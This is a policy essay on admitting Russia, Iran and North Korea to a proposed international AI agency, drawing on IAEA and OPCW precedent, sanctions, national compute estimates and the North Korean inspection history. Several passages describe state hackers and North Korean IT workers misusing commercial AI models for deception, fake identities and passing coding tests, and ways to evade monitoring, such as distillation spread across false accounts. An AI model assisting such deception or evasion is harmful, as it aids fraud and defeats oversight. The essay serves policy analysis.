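# Should Russia, Iran and North Korea be members of an international AI agency?

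## What would it mean for Russia, Iran or North Korea to belong to an AI agency?

An international AI agency is a proposed intergovernmental body that would set rules for advanced AI and verify that states follow them. No body with those powers exists. The idea became prominent in spring 2023, when Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, three founders of OpenAI, called for an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to oversee work on superintelligence. UN Secretary-General António Guterres soon backed them. *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a Carnegie Endowment paper that recounts this history, argues that no single body could do the whole job. It predicts a patchwork of institutions, some open to every state and some only to like-minded ones.

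Belfield (2024) proposes a more definite design in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. The agency would share the benefits of AI and monitor whether states control their largest training runs, eventually through audits and inspections of data centres. Only states that complied could import the most advanced chips. The scheme depends on compute, the processing power needed to train and run AI models. Training a leading model takes very large, visible data centres, and at many steps of the chip supply chain only one to three companies can do the work. Belfield expects the agency to grow out of cooperation among allies, which leaves open what to do about states that those allies regard as adversaries or have sanctioned, most obviously Russia, Iran and North Korea.

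### The IAEA and the OPCW

The IAEA, founded in 1957, promotes civil nuclear energy and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. These checks, called safeguards, consist of declarations, measurements and inspections. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, counted 178 member states, which all meet once a year in a General Conference. A 35-seat Board of Governors runs the agency between meetings. States with advanced nuclear technology get 13 of the seats, and the Conference elects the other 22 members. A Director General heads the staff.

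Under Article XII of the IAEA Statute, inspectors report violations to the Director General, who passes the reports to the Board. If the Board agrees that the state has broken its obligations (a non-compliance finding), it calls on the state to put things right and reports the case to all members, the UN Security Council and the UN General Assembly. The Board can also cut off the agency's assistance, and the General Conference can suspend a persistent violator's rights. The IAEA itself can do nothing harsher, and sanctions and military action are up to the Security Council.

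The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) does similar work for the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997. Its inspectors visit chemical plants, watch states destroy their stockpiles and investigate alleged attacks. It has 193 members, and its 41-seat Executive Council plays the same role as the IAEA's Board. Under the convention's *Article VIII*, the Council first asks a state under suspicion to remedy the situation by a set date. It can then take the matter to the conference of all members, and in cases of "particular gravity and urgency" it goes directly to the UN General Assembly and Security Council.

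The IAEA and the OPCW differ most in how they admit members. To join the IAEA, a state needs a recommendation from the Board and the approval of the General Conference, and both must judge it "able and willing" to carry out its obligations. Any state that joins the Chemical Weapons Convention automatically becomes a member of the OPCW, without any such judgement, and the other members cannot expel it. If an AI agency copied the OPCW's rules, its founders would not get to decide whether Iran is fit to join.

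### Five things that "membership" covers

Membership covers at least five things: belonging to the organisation, being bound by the treaty it verifies, accepting inspections, sitting on the governing council, and receiving benefits or staff posts. People who argue about admitting a hostile state tend to treat these as one thing, but states have often had some of them without the rest.

In the nuclear field, a state's membership of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and its obligations rest on separate documents. The Statute creates the agency. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) obliges states without nuclear weapons not to acquire them, and each such state then signs its own safeguards agreement with the IAEA. North Korea joined the IAEA in 1974 and the NPT in 1985. On 13 June 1994 it left the agency but not the treaty, and an IAEA fact sheet records the agency's view that the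 safeguards agreement remained binding. North Korea had announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 1993 and then suspended the announcement. According to a United Nations record of the exchange, the IAEA's Director General told North Korea's government that its obligations continued in full because of that suspension. North Korea answered, in a document that the United Nations (1994) circulated, that it had a "unique NPT status" and had to accept only a narrower kind of inspection.

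Iran could end up in the opposite position, inside the IAEA but outside the NPT. Its members of parliament were discussing leaving the treaty in November 2026, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). Ten days later a senior lawmaker said that several bills were ready and awaited a decision by the country's leadership, according to RIA Novosti's *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат* (2026). Leaving the treaty would not end Iran's membership of the IAEA, to which India, Israel and Pakistan have belonged for decades without joining the NPT. But it would end Iran's duty to accept inspections of all its nuclear material, which applies only while it is a party to the treaty. Neither split can occur with chemical weapons, because the organisation's members are exactly the states that are party to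 the treaty.

**Accepting inspections.** Iran is an IAEA member and a party to the NPT, yet it still keeps inspectors out of its most important sites. Since Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, it has allowed occasional visits to undamaged facilities such as the Bushehr power reactor but refused access to the bombed ones. In September 2026 the IAEA's Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Russia, one of the three that voted against, can lawfully limit inspections because the NPT recognises it as a nuclear-weapon state. Inspectors may visit only the civil facilities that Russia chooses to offer. An AI treaty that exempted military data centres would likewise allow countries to be full members while opening little to inspectors.

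Membership in an agency does not guarantee **a seat on its council**. At any given time, about four in five IAEA members are not on its Board. Seats have not always depended on treaty obligations either. The IAEA's *Country Factsheets Democratic People's Republic of Korea* shows North Korea on the Board from 1979 to 1981, several years before it joined the NPT.

**Benefits and posts.** On 10 June 1994 the IAEA Board stopped all non-medical technical assistance to North Korea, which was still a member and left three days later. The Chemical Weapons Convention reserves staff posts for citizens of its parties, so North Koreans are ineligible because their government never joined. The IAEA Statute has no such restriction and requires only competence, integrity and wide geographical recruitment. Both texts forbid staff to take instructions from any government, but an official whose family lives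 under an authoritarian government may find it hard to refuse them.

### UN sanctions and national sanctions

The UN Charter obliges every UN member to carry out Security Council sanctions, which each government must put into effect through its own law. Sanctions that the United States or the European Union adopts alone bind only people and companies under its jurisdiction, although US sanctions reach further in practice because many foreign banks and suppliers depend on the US market. Within an AI agency, UN sanctions would limit what any member could send to the sanctioned state, while US or EU sanctions would limit only some members.

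All three states face American and European sanctions. Those on Russia date from 2014 and grew enormously after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The UN position differs from state to state, as does each state's place in the nuclear and chemical bodies. As of December 2026:

| | IAEA | NPT | OPCW | UN sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Member, with a Board seat | Party, as a nuclear-weapon state | Member | None |
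| Iran | Member | Party; exit bills drafted | Member | Restored September 2025; Russia and China reject this |
| North Korea | Left in 1994 | Announced its exit in 2003; legal status disputed | Never joined | In force since 2006 |

Russia is under no UN sanctions because it can veto them. A Security Council resolution needs nine of fifteen votes and no vote against from any of the five permanent members: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on recommending a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on sanctions, so Russia can block sanctions against itself as well as its partners. The sanctions on North Korea and the original ones on Iran exist because Russia once voted for them. In March 2024, however, a Russian veto ended the work of the UN experts who tracked violations of the North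 Korea sanctions, though the sanctions themselves stayed in force.

Iran's case is the contested one. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, the Security Council lifted its sanctions on Iran through Resolution 2231, which included a "snapback" provision. If a party to the deal complained of serious non-performance, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so a single veto was enough to bring the sanctions back. France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered snapback, and the sanctions returned on 27 September 2025. They freeze Iranian assets abroad, halt arms deals and penalise work on ballistic missiles.

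Russia calls the snapback illegal. Press TV, an Iranian state outlet, reports in *Russia, China reject Western push to use UNSC against Iran* (2026) that both Russia and China treat Resolution 2231 as expired. If the European complaint was valid, the old resolutions bind every UN member, including Russia and China. Otherwise, Resolution 2231 expired in October 2025 and Iran is under no UN sanctions. No court has settled the question, and the Council cannot settle it either. On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed a US proposal to extend the mandate of the expert panel that was to monitor the sanctions, which had won eleven votes, according to the Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). The Council had never approved any members for the panel.

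Both the IAEA and the OPCW refer their most serious cases to the Security Council. In 2006 an IAEA report on Iran led to a series of sanctions resolutions. After the report of September 2026, the Arms Control Association considered any Council action unlikely. An AI agency that also referred its most serious cases to the Council could expose a violation by Russia or one of its partners, but any penalty would have to come from outside the Council.

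### The case for letting them in and the case for keeping them out

The main argument for including them is that inspectors can enter a country only with its government's consent, and a state that has not joined the treaty has no duty to declare a data centre or open one. Because the treaty's rules don't bind that state, other governments have no finding of a violation to act on. A member that cheats leaves more evidence. Other governments know that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade, because the IAEA had been keeping count before it lost access. By contrast, Wasil and colleagues describe how the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme while it was a party to the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectorate, until defectors revealed the programme. States shut out of a group may also form a rival one, a danger that *Envisioning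 a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* raises in praising Britain's decision to invite China to its 2023 AI Safety Summit.

Opponents answer that membership would let a hostile state do harm that it could not do from outside. It could hold up decisions, as Russia has been accused of doing with updates to the control lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls and decides by consensus. It could learn from confidential reports what inspectors look for and what they miss. It could collect technology or assistance and then leave, as the IAEA Statute lets members do by written notice. An unrelated dispute could also lead it to withdraw the access that justified admitting it. Russia halted inspections under New START, its nuclear arms treaty with the United States, in 2022 and suspended its participation the next year, giving Western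 support for Ukraine as the main reason. A smaller group of governments that trust one another could at least act quickly.

Supporters mainly want the treaty obligation and the inspections, while opponents mainly fear the council seat, the staff posts and the benefits, so the two arguments conflict less than they seem to. An agency could in principle offer the obligation and inspections without the rest. But a government has little reason to admit inspectors from a body in which it has no say, and both existing models promise members a good deal of equality. The IAEA Statute rests on the "sovereign equality" of its members, and the Chemical Weapons Convention gives every party the right to a turn on the Council. An agency that withheld the vote would have to offer something else in return for inspections. In Belfield's scheme, that is chips, which sanctions are meant to deny these three states.

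"Hostile" is one side's word, and the Russian, Iranian and North Korean governments see the United States as the hostile member. All three complain that international agencies are used as political tools against them. Russia, China and Iran jointly said that the IAEA Board's report of September 2026 lacked a legal basis and risked "politicizing what should fundamentally remain a technical matter". Iran's UN mission accused the United States and its allies of abusing the Security Council for political purposes. North Korea accused IAEA officials of partiality when it announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 1993.

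Any government facing a non-compliance finding has a motive to call it political, so the complaint alone proves little, but Iran's has some basis in fact. The United States left the 2015 deal in 2018, while IAEA reports still showed Iran complying, and in 2025 it bombed sites that the agency was supposed to inspect. Iran's ambassador to the IAEA now says that the damage makes safe access "materially impossible". President Masoud Pezeshkian has said that Iran would accept verification, but only as part of a wider diplomatic agreement. The Arms Control Association reported that the US ambassador to the IAEA, Wells Griffith, defended the Board's September resolution on behalf of the United States, France, Germany and the United Kingdom as a message that safeguards obligations "are not optional".

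## What AI activity in these three countries is there to monitor?

The agency that Belfield proposes would watch the largest training runs, so what it could monitor in a country depends first on how much compute is there. Analysts measure compute in H100-equivalents: the number of H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2023, that would supply the same computing speed. Stanford University's AI institute, Stanford HAI (2026), puts the world's total at 17.1 million and its growth since 2022 at 3.3 times a year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that since 2022, 72 per cent of AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including the chips China makes itself. The first two rows below apply those shares to Stanford's total. The Russian figure covers a single machine, because no reliable national total is public.

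| | AI compute, in H100-equivalents | Able to train a frontier model now? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | About 12 million | Yes |
| China | About 1.7 million | Yes, though its models trail the best American ones by some months |
| Russia | About 500 in its largest disclosed machine, reported out of service since October 2026 | No |
| Iran | No reliable public figure | Almost certainly not |
| North Korea | No reliable public figure | Almost certainly not |

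### Russia

Russia's most powerful disclosed supercomputer, Chervonenkis, belongs to Yandex, the country's main search company. It has 1,592 Nvidia A100 chips, a model from 2020, according to Yandex's *Supercomputers*. An A100 is about a third as fast as its successor, the H100, so the whole machine is equivalent to about 500 H100s. Running continuously for a year at 40 per cent of its theoretical speed (a typical rate for large training runs), it would carry out about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Public estimates of the operations used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, are around 2 × 10²⁵, which would take Chervonenkis about three years. Estimates for the largest training runs of 2025 are around 5 × 10²⁶, which would take it about 80 years.

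An older Tom's Hardware article, *Russia Plans to Use Banned Nvidia H100 GPUs*, lists seven Russian supercomputers, all running on Nvidia chips. Three belong to Yandex, two to the state-owned bank Sber, and one each to Moscow State University and the telecoms company MTS. Even if all seven had been as large as Yandex's Chervonenkis, together they would have amounted to 3,500 H100-equivalents, about 0.02 per cent of the world's total.

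Russia probably has much more AI hardware than the list shows. Its companies have also bought AI servers through "parallel import", which means importing branded goods through third countries without the maker's consent. These deliveries once numbered in the thousands of servers but have fallen sharply, according to CNews' *Российский бизнес ищет новые каналы поставок GPU-серверов* (2026). Suppose 5,000 servers had arrived with eight H100-class chips in each. A single machine that joined all 40,000 chips could repeat GPT-4's training in about two weeks, and one of the largest training runs of 2025 in a year. The real stock is probably weaker and scattered among many buyers, but outsiders can only guess at it. Declarations to an agency, checked by inspectors, would provide a count.

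Much of the disclosed capacity is now out of action. Between 7 and 11 October 2026, Ukrainian drones hit Yandex data centres in Sasovo, Kaluga and Vladimir. Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex's data centers could set back Russia's AI development* (2026), republished from the independent Russian outlet T-invariant, reports that all three Yandex supercomputers are out of service indefinitely. Four specialists told T-invariant that soot had probably reached the electronics through cooling systems that draw in outside air. They estimated, from outside the company, that cleaning could take months and replacing ruined Nvidia chips could take years. The Moscow Times' *Russia's AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) is less pessimistic. It reports that the Yandex and Sber sites hit that month held about 11 per cent of Russia's data centre capacity, that most services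 were running again by November, and that full repairs could take up to six months.

Russia will struggle to replace advanced American chips. It makes none of its own, and US sanctions have halted imports, according to *Kazakhstan boosts AI co-operation with Russia* (2026), a Reuters article published by AsiaOne. German Gref, Sber's chief executive, went to China in May 2026 to ask about the best Chinese chips, but the talks were inconclusive. Huawei has few to spare. It hoped to make 750,000 Ascend 950PR chips in 2026, but Tom's Hardware reports production problems and large orders from Chinese companies, including $5.6 billion from ByteDance. In October, a Russian government working group proposed allowing foreign AI processors in state systems and critical infrastructure because no domestic ones exist, according to CNews.

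Russia is also struggling to build data centres. TechCentral.ie counts 128 Russian projects at some stage of planning but only 42 under construction, and the volume of active construction fell by more than 41 per cent between May 2023 and May 2026. These figures seem at odds with the plan described in *Russia turning Siberia into an AI computing hub* (Aris, 2026) for Siberian data centres to run on cheap hydropower and sell computing to China.

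Sber's GigaChat and Yandex's models are the main Russian rivals to ChatGPT. Gref said in September 2026 that a lack of compute had left Russian models about half a year behind Chinese ones, according to the technology magazine Computerra. That is a surprisingly small gap for a country with so few chips. It may be partly because Russian developers can start from published Chinese models, as T-Bank did when it built its T-pro model on Alibaba's Qwen. Gref also wants more chips, so he has a reason to describe the gap as one that chips would close.

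Military AI work is the hardest to see. Katerina Tikhonova, widely reported to be Vladimir Putin's daughter, heads the AI institute at Moscow State University, where all four laboratories do "dual-use" work, according to T-invariant (2024). She named drones and the oil and gas industry as the priorities. Even senior researchers at the university cannot use the institute's newest supercomputer, MSU-270, according to *Russia Builds Nvidia-Powered MSU-270 Supercomputer Restricted to Elite Circle*, a report by the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media based on T-invariant's work. An agency would ask to see MSU-270, but Russia could call it a military site.

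Other military uses of AI don't need a supercomputer. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer made for robots, inside an Iranian-designed Shahed drone that Russia had launched. It was connected to a thermal camera so that the drone could pick out a target without satellite navigation. *AI Has Enhanced Iran's Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict*, a study by the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, describes the case. Inspecting data centres would reveal nothing about such a drone.

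### Iran

Iran's national AI programme began with an order from its then Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, in 2021. Parliament approved a National Artificial Intelligence Document in June 2024 and a National Artificial Intelligence Organization under the president in late 2025, according to a blog post by Davidi for the Times of Israel. In March 2025 Vice-President Hossein Afshin unveiled a prototype of a national AI platform, which was to run on domestic infrastructure so that it would keep working under sanctions or if internet access were cut. Iran International, a broadcaster critical of the government, reported that the final version was due in March 2026.

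The United States and Israel began a new round of air strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026, during an 88-day internet blackout that had started on 8 January amid mass protests. Recorded Future concludes that sanctions and isolation had already severely held back Iran's AI programme.

It is unclear how much hardware Iran has. Iran Daily's *Iran to launch national GPU farm for AI training by late September*, apparently from 2025, quotes Afshin as saying that the government had obtained the equipment for a shared national data centre. Sanctions block Nvidia from selling to Iranian companies (The National, 2025), so any Nvidia chips in the centre would have had to come through intermediaries. An inspector could easily count them, and the agency would also learn something about who supplied them.

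Iran's partnership with Russia will not do much for Iran's supply of chips. In December 2025 the two countries' digital ministries agreed to cooperate on AI, cybersecurity, digital government, the digital economy and blockchain. Deputy ministers Alexander Shoitov and Meysam Abedi signed the agreement in Moscow at the fifth meeting of a joint working group, according to *Iran, Russia sign agreement on cooperation in AI* (2025), a report by the Russian state news agency TASS. The report mentions no chips or shared data centres, and Russia has few chips to share.

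Software and military experience move between these countries more easily. Recorded Future, citing leaked company records published by the journalists' network Forbidden Stories, reports that Iranian security bodies have used the Russian facial recognition system FindFace since 2019. According to press reports, Russia also sent Iran drone parts and tactical advice during the 2026 war. It is not known whether any of those drones carried AI. Between 28 February and 1 June 2026, no public examination of a downed Iranian drone identified AI components, although Iranian commanders had boasted about AI weapons for years. During the fighting, the commanders mentioned AI only as a target, threatening Western technology companies and AI data centres in the Gulf.

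The best evidence of Iranian AI use concerns hacking and propaganda. Google and OpenAI have reported that groups linked to Iran used their models to research targets, write code and deceptive messages, and translate text. Recorded Future judges that AI made existing methods faster and cheaper without changing them much. Much of this work ran on the computers of American companies, which detected it, so an inspector in Tehran would not have found it.

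### North Korea

North Korea publishes far less AI research than the leading countries, according to 38 North's *North Korea's International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024). The study warns that publication counts are a poor measure of ability, and its database leaves out domestic journals such as Kim Il Sung University's. A secretive government also has good reason not to publish its most useful work.

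North Korea has been importing large quantities of electronics from China, including high-end computers and graphics processors for hacking and AI, according to Daily NK's *North Korea smuggles high-end computers and GPUs from China* (2026). Daily NK is a Seoul-based outlet that relies on anonymous sources inside North Korea, so its reports are difficult to check. OECD's *North Korea Uses Banned AI Hardware to Boost Crypto Theft* (2025) makes a similar claim about Nvidia chips, but it is a machine-written summary of press coverage and adds little independent support. Neither source provides a basis for estimating the country's total compute.

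Thousands of North Korean IT specialists abroad use false identities to get remote jobs with foreign companies, and send their pay home. AI has made this easier. The workers use language models to write applications and answer interview questions, and from the third quarter of 2025 they made growing use of altered faces and voices, according to 38 North's *North Korea's Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* (2026). They have also used Anthropic's models to invent work histories, pass coding tests and do the work once hired, according to *AI In Cyber And The UN's Role In Competitive Global Disorder*, an article in a defence journal.

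Some North Korean IT workers look for jobs in AI development. 38 North describes one worker who, on the day of an interview, had interest from about 20 other companies, all for AI development roles. This account comes from an investigator's unpublished notes. These jobs bring in money and training, and a minority of the workers also have permission to steal their employers' technology. 38 North links this to Research Center 227, a new AI unit of the military intelligence service, set up near the universities that train the country's hackers. The claim that stolen technology is then used in domestic AI projects is partly inference.

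Military claims need even more caution. In February 2026, Kim Jong Un said that a new 600-millimetre rocket launcher used AI, according to ISW (2026), a US research institute that follows military affairs. North Korea is also experimenting with autonomous systems and attack drones, and 38 North describes some of them as early-stage.

### What inspectors inside the country could see

At a declared data centre, inspectors could count the chips, record their serial numbers and compare the electricity meter reading with the declared use. They would need the operator's logs or monitoring equipment on the machines to find out what the chips had been computing.

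Undeclared sites are harder to monitor, particularly in countries with little compute. A leading American AI data centre draws hundreds of megawatts or more, and satellite images can show it being built. Yandex lists its Chervonenkis supercomputer at 583 kilowatts, which an ordinary industrial building could supply, so two or three machines of that size would be easy to hide.

Governments at war also have a reason to hide ordinary data centres. Information about Russian companies' data centres is already confidential, and after the October strikes, Ukraine could use a list of their addresses if it leaked from the agency. Iran could make the same argument after two rounds of bombing.

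A state with little compute of its own has four other ways to obtain advanced AI, and they leave very different traces.

**Buying chips through third countries** leaves the most to monitor, because the chips are physical hardware that has to be kept somewhere. The scale can be large. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally through 2025, with a median of 660,000, about a third of China's total. Some of the evidence is in customs data. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. An inspector who found such chips in a declared Russian or Iranian data centre could read their serial numbers, but only the manufacturer or dealer could say who first bought them. If the chips were outside declared data centres, the supplier's records might be the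 only lead. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, therefore includes a draft rule that would require companies to notify the US government about chip transactions.

With **rented computing**, the chips stay abroad. Putin recently signed a decree that lets Russian companies use foreign data centres if the security services approve. Neighbouring Kazakhstan is an obvious candidate. Yandex is the biggest employer there, according to its president, and the Kazakh company Freedom Holding is ordering up to 300 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. At the usual eight chips per server, 300 servers would have about ten times the compute of Yandex's supercomputer Chervonenkis. There is no evidence that Russian companies will get to use these servers, and neither Sber nor Yandex has said whether it will move services abroad.

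North Korea could also rent computing power that it cannot build itself, according to a 38 North study summarised in hi-tech.ua's *North Korea is likely using artificial intelligence and cloud services*. The study recommends that cloud companies vet customers more strictly. Inspectors in Moscow or Pyongyang might find a contract or a payment, but the provider would hold the usage records. An agency could therefore check Russian use of a Kazakh data centre if Kazakhstan were a member, whether or not Russia was. Providers would still have to detect front companies. Banning rentals to a hostile state would be easier to enforce, but it would also push the state towards smuggled chips.

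The developer of an **open-weight model** publishes the model's trained parameters for anyone to download. The download takes hours at most, and the copy fits on a few ordinary drives. After that, neither an inspector nor the developer can tell what happens to the copy. The only reliable check is before publication, when the developer or its government can test the model and decide whether to release it. Since the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, an agency that wanted to limit what North Korea could download would need China's cooperation more than North Korea's.

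The last route is **distillation**, in which a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. This costs far less than developing the same abilities from scratch, though the copy is usually weaker than the original. Most public accusations have been against Chinese companies, such as OpenAI's complaint about DeepSeek in early 2025. An inspector in the copying country would see at most a modest training run and a large collection of text that could have come from anywhere. The company that runs the stronger model has a better chance of detecting distillation, because it can look for accounts that send unusual numbers of systematic questions. A customer who spreads the questions over many false accounts may still escape notice, and North Korea has long experience with using false identities.

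### Are they too weak to matter?

Kiselev (2026), in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, blames Russia's failure to compete in AI on weak property rights, the lack of independent courts, the war, sanctions and the departure of huge numbers of specialists. He considers GigaChat a niche product for the home market, particularly the state sector. Iran had a technology boom in the 2010s, but members of the elite seized the successful companies and many entrepreneurs gave up. Kiselev expects both countries to stagnate as long as a small circle holds all the power.

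The hardware figures support him. If world compute keeps growing 3.3 times a year, the share held by a country that adds no compute for four years will shrink by a factor of about 120. Chinese chips will not soon close the gap either. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips.

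But a country can fall further behind the frontier and still become more dangerous. Suppose that better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, which is close to published estimates for language models. A training run that would take a repaired Chervonenkis 80 years today would then take it one year by the end of 2030. Running a finished model takes even less computation. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model, matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. A model of that size can run on a single one of Chervonenkis's 1,592 chips. The comparison shows how quickly hardware requirements can fall, although matching scores do not make the two models equal, since small models often do best on the kinds of task that benchmarks test.

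So far the record of actual harm is mixed. Recorded Future cites one security company's finding that AI cut the preparatory research for attacks on American industrial systems to minutes. It also cites another company's study of an apparently Iranian hacking campaign from January 2026, in which AI tools could not make up for hasty work and a lack of technical understanding. Iran's most effective weapons in the 2026 war, massed missiles and drones and the disruption of shipping, did not depend on advanced AI. Better models may change this by supplying the skill those hackers lacked.

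The value of monitoring the three states therefore depends largely on the agency's purpose. If its job is to control the most advanced training runs, inspections would mainly confirm that none of the three has one. If its job is to keep a fixed level of ability out of hostile hands, such as the ability to design a pathogen or shut down a power grid, their weakness in AI delays them in reaching that level, and the length of the delay depends largely on what American and Chinese developers publish. Inspections would also become less useful as training costs fell. Once a half-megawatt machine can train a dangerous model, inspectors who rely on finding very large data centres will probably miss it.

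## What did IAEA inspections find in North Korea and Iran, and why did they stop?

IAEA inspectors have missed a hidden nuclear programme before, in Iraq, which they visited regularly. Iraq had belonged to the IAEA since 1959 and to the NPT since 1969. Inspectors checked its declared nuclear material about twice a year in the 1980s and found all of it in place, as they did again in November 1990. Five months later, after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, Security Council Resolution 687 gave inspectors the right to look anywhere in the country. They discovered a programme that employed thousands of people to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, the research centre near Baghdad where inspectors had been counting reactor fuel, but in buildings that were not on their list.

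The inspectors had counted accurately, but they went only to places Iraq had declared, even though its safeguards agreement covered all nuclear material in the country. They could ask for a "special inspection" at an undeclared site but had never done so. Iraq had also chosen to enrich uranium by electromagnetic separation, a method that the United States had given up after the Second World War and that few export officials were watching for.

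After this failure the IAEA began to use satellite images and intelligence from member governments, and its laboratories learned to analyze much smaller traces of nuclear material. In 1992 the Board reaffirmed that inspectors could demand access to undeclared sites. Inspections began that spring in North Korea, which was the first hard case.

### The plutonium that did not match its waste

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985 and should have had a safeguards agreement in force within 18 months. It took more than six years, partly because the IAEA initially sent it the wrong model text and partly because North Korea wanted American nuclear weapons removed from South Korea first. The agreement took effect on 10 April 1992.

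On 4 May North Korea submitted its first report. It listed a nearly finished plant at Yongbyon, the country's main nuclear centre, for reprocessing used reactor fuel, which means dissolving it and separating out the plutonium. The government declared that it had reprocessed fuel there only once, in 1990, using damaged rods from its small 5-megawatt reactor, and had obtained about 90 grams of plutonium, far less than the several kilograms needed for a bomb.

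Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the liquid waste. By July the results had begun to contradict the declaration, according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993).

The plutonium and the waste could not have come from the same fuel. The longer uranium fuel stays in a reactor, the more plutonium-240 it contains relative to plutonium-239. Reprocessing does not change this ratio, and it always leaves a little plutonium in the waste. If a country reprocesses one batch of fuel once, the plutonium it extracts must therefore have the same ratio as the plutonium left in the waste. In a briefing to the Security Council published by the IAEA (1993), Hans Blix, then the agency's Director General, compared North Korea's samples to two gloves that do not match. The mismatch meant that there had to be both plutonium and waste that North Korea had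 not declared.

Chemists can also date a separation. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the clock starts again at zero. After *t* years,

americium-241 ÷ remaining plutonium-241 = e^(λt) − 1, where λ = ln 2 ÷ 14.3 ≈ 0.0485 per year.

The ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 is about 5 per cent one year after separation, 10 per cent after two and 16 per cent after three. Americium-241 decays so slowly that its loss hardly affects these figures. If North Korea had separated all its plutonium in 1990, every sample would have given the same age. Blix told the Council only that there seemed to have been several operations. Later accounts of the analysis list three, in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

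The samples could not show how much plutonium was missing. Blix said that it might be grams or kilograms.

An AI agency would have no measurement as good as isotope ratios, which a government cannot falsify. The operator of a data centre can edit the log of what its chips computed.

### The demand for a special inspection

According to Blix, a few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but separating each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste, so inspectors looked for the waste. In September 1992 North Korea let two IAEA officials into a building near the reprocessing plant, where they saw a single storey containing some military equipment. Satellite images taken during the building's construction, supplied by another government, showed a lower storey laid out like a waste store. Landscaping now hid that storey. At a second site, images showed another apparent waste store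 being covered with earth. The road to it had disappeared, and there were new trees and shrubs on top.

Blix first asked for an informal visit, which he thought North Korea would find easier to accept. When that failed, he formally requested a special inspection on 9 February 1993. The IAEA may demand one when the information a state provides and the results of routine inspections are together not enough for the agency to do its job. It can then seek access to records and places that routine inspections don't cover.

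North Korea objected that both sites were military and that the IAEA was relying on information from a third party. The IAEA answered that calling a site military did not exempt it from inspection if there was reason to think it held nuclear waste, and that it only wanted to see what was under the floor. Its own samples had raised the doubts, so it could not ignore the images. If the founders of an AI agency want inspectors to use intelligence from member governments, they should write that into the treaty.

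The Board looked at the images in a closed session and, on 25 February, called on North Korea to open the sites. On 10 March North Korea replied that it could not consider receiving inspectors during a joint US–South Korean military exercise. Two days later it announced its withdrawal from the NPT.

On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance for refusing access to inspectors and reported it to the Security Council. Nobody had proved that North Korea had diverted plutonium to a weapon, but the safeguards agreement also lets the Board act when the IAEA "is not able to verify" that there has been no diversion. The Council adopted a resolution on 11 May by 13 votes to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining, according to a history on a United Nations website. The resolution called on North Korea to reconsider but imposed no sanctions.

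North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June 1993, one day before it would have taken effect. It then allowed so little inspection that by December Blix reported a further deterioration. According to a 1994 IAEA report, inspectors had done no work in the country since September, and the IAEA refused to let the scope of its inspections depend on North Korea's talks with another government (the United States).

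Inspectors lost their last chance to reconstruct North Korea's plutonium history in May and June 1994, when operators removed about 8,000 fuel rods from the 5-megawatt reactor and mixed them up. The inspectors had wanted to set aside rods from known positions in the core and measure them to find out whether this was the reactor's original fuel or whether North Korea had secretly replaced some of it in 1989. North Korea left the IAEA on 13 June 1994.

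The IAEA has rarely used special inspections since. In the next three decades it did not demand another from an unwilling state, even when Syria kept inspectors away from sites linked to a suspected secret reactor. North Korea's exit had shown that a state might respond to such a demand by leaving.

### Eight years of monitoring without membership

In October 1994 the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea agreed to freeze its reactor and reprocessing plant and stop building two much larger reactors, in return for 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year and, eventually, two power reactors of a type less suited to making bomb material. IAEA inspectors stayed at Yongbyon to monitor the freeze. Seals and cameras covered the equipment, and the 8,000 fuel rods were stored in sealed canisters. The inspectors still could not visit the two waste sites, because the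 deal postponed the question of how much plutonium North Korea had already made until the new power reactors were well advanced.

So inspectors worked in North Korea for about eight years after it left the IAEA, compared with less than a year of reasonably normal inspections while it was a member. The United States was giving North Korea something in return for their presence.

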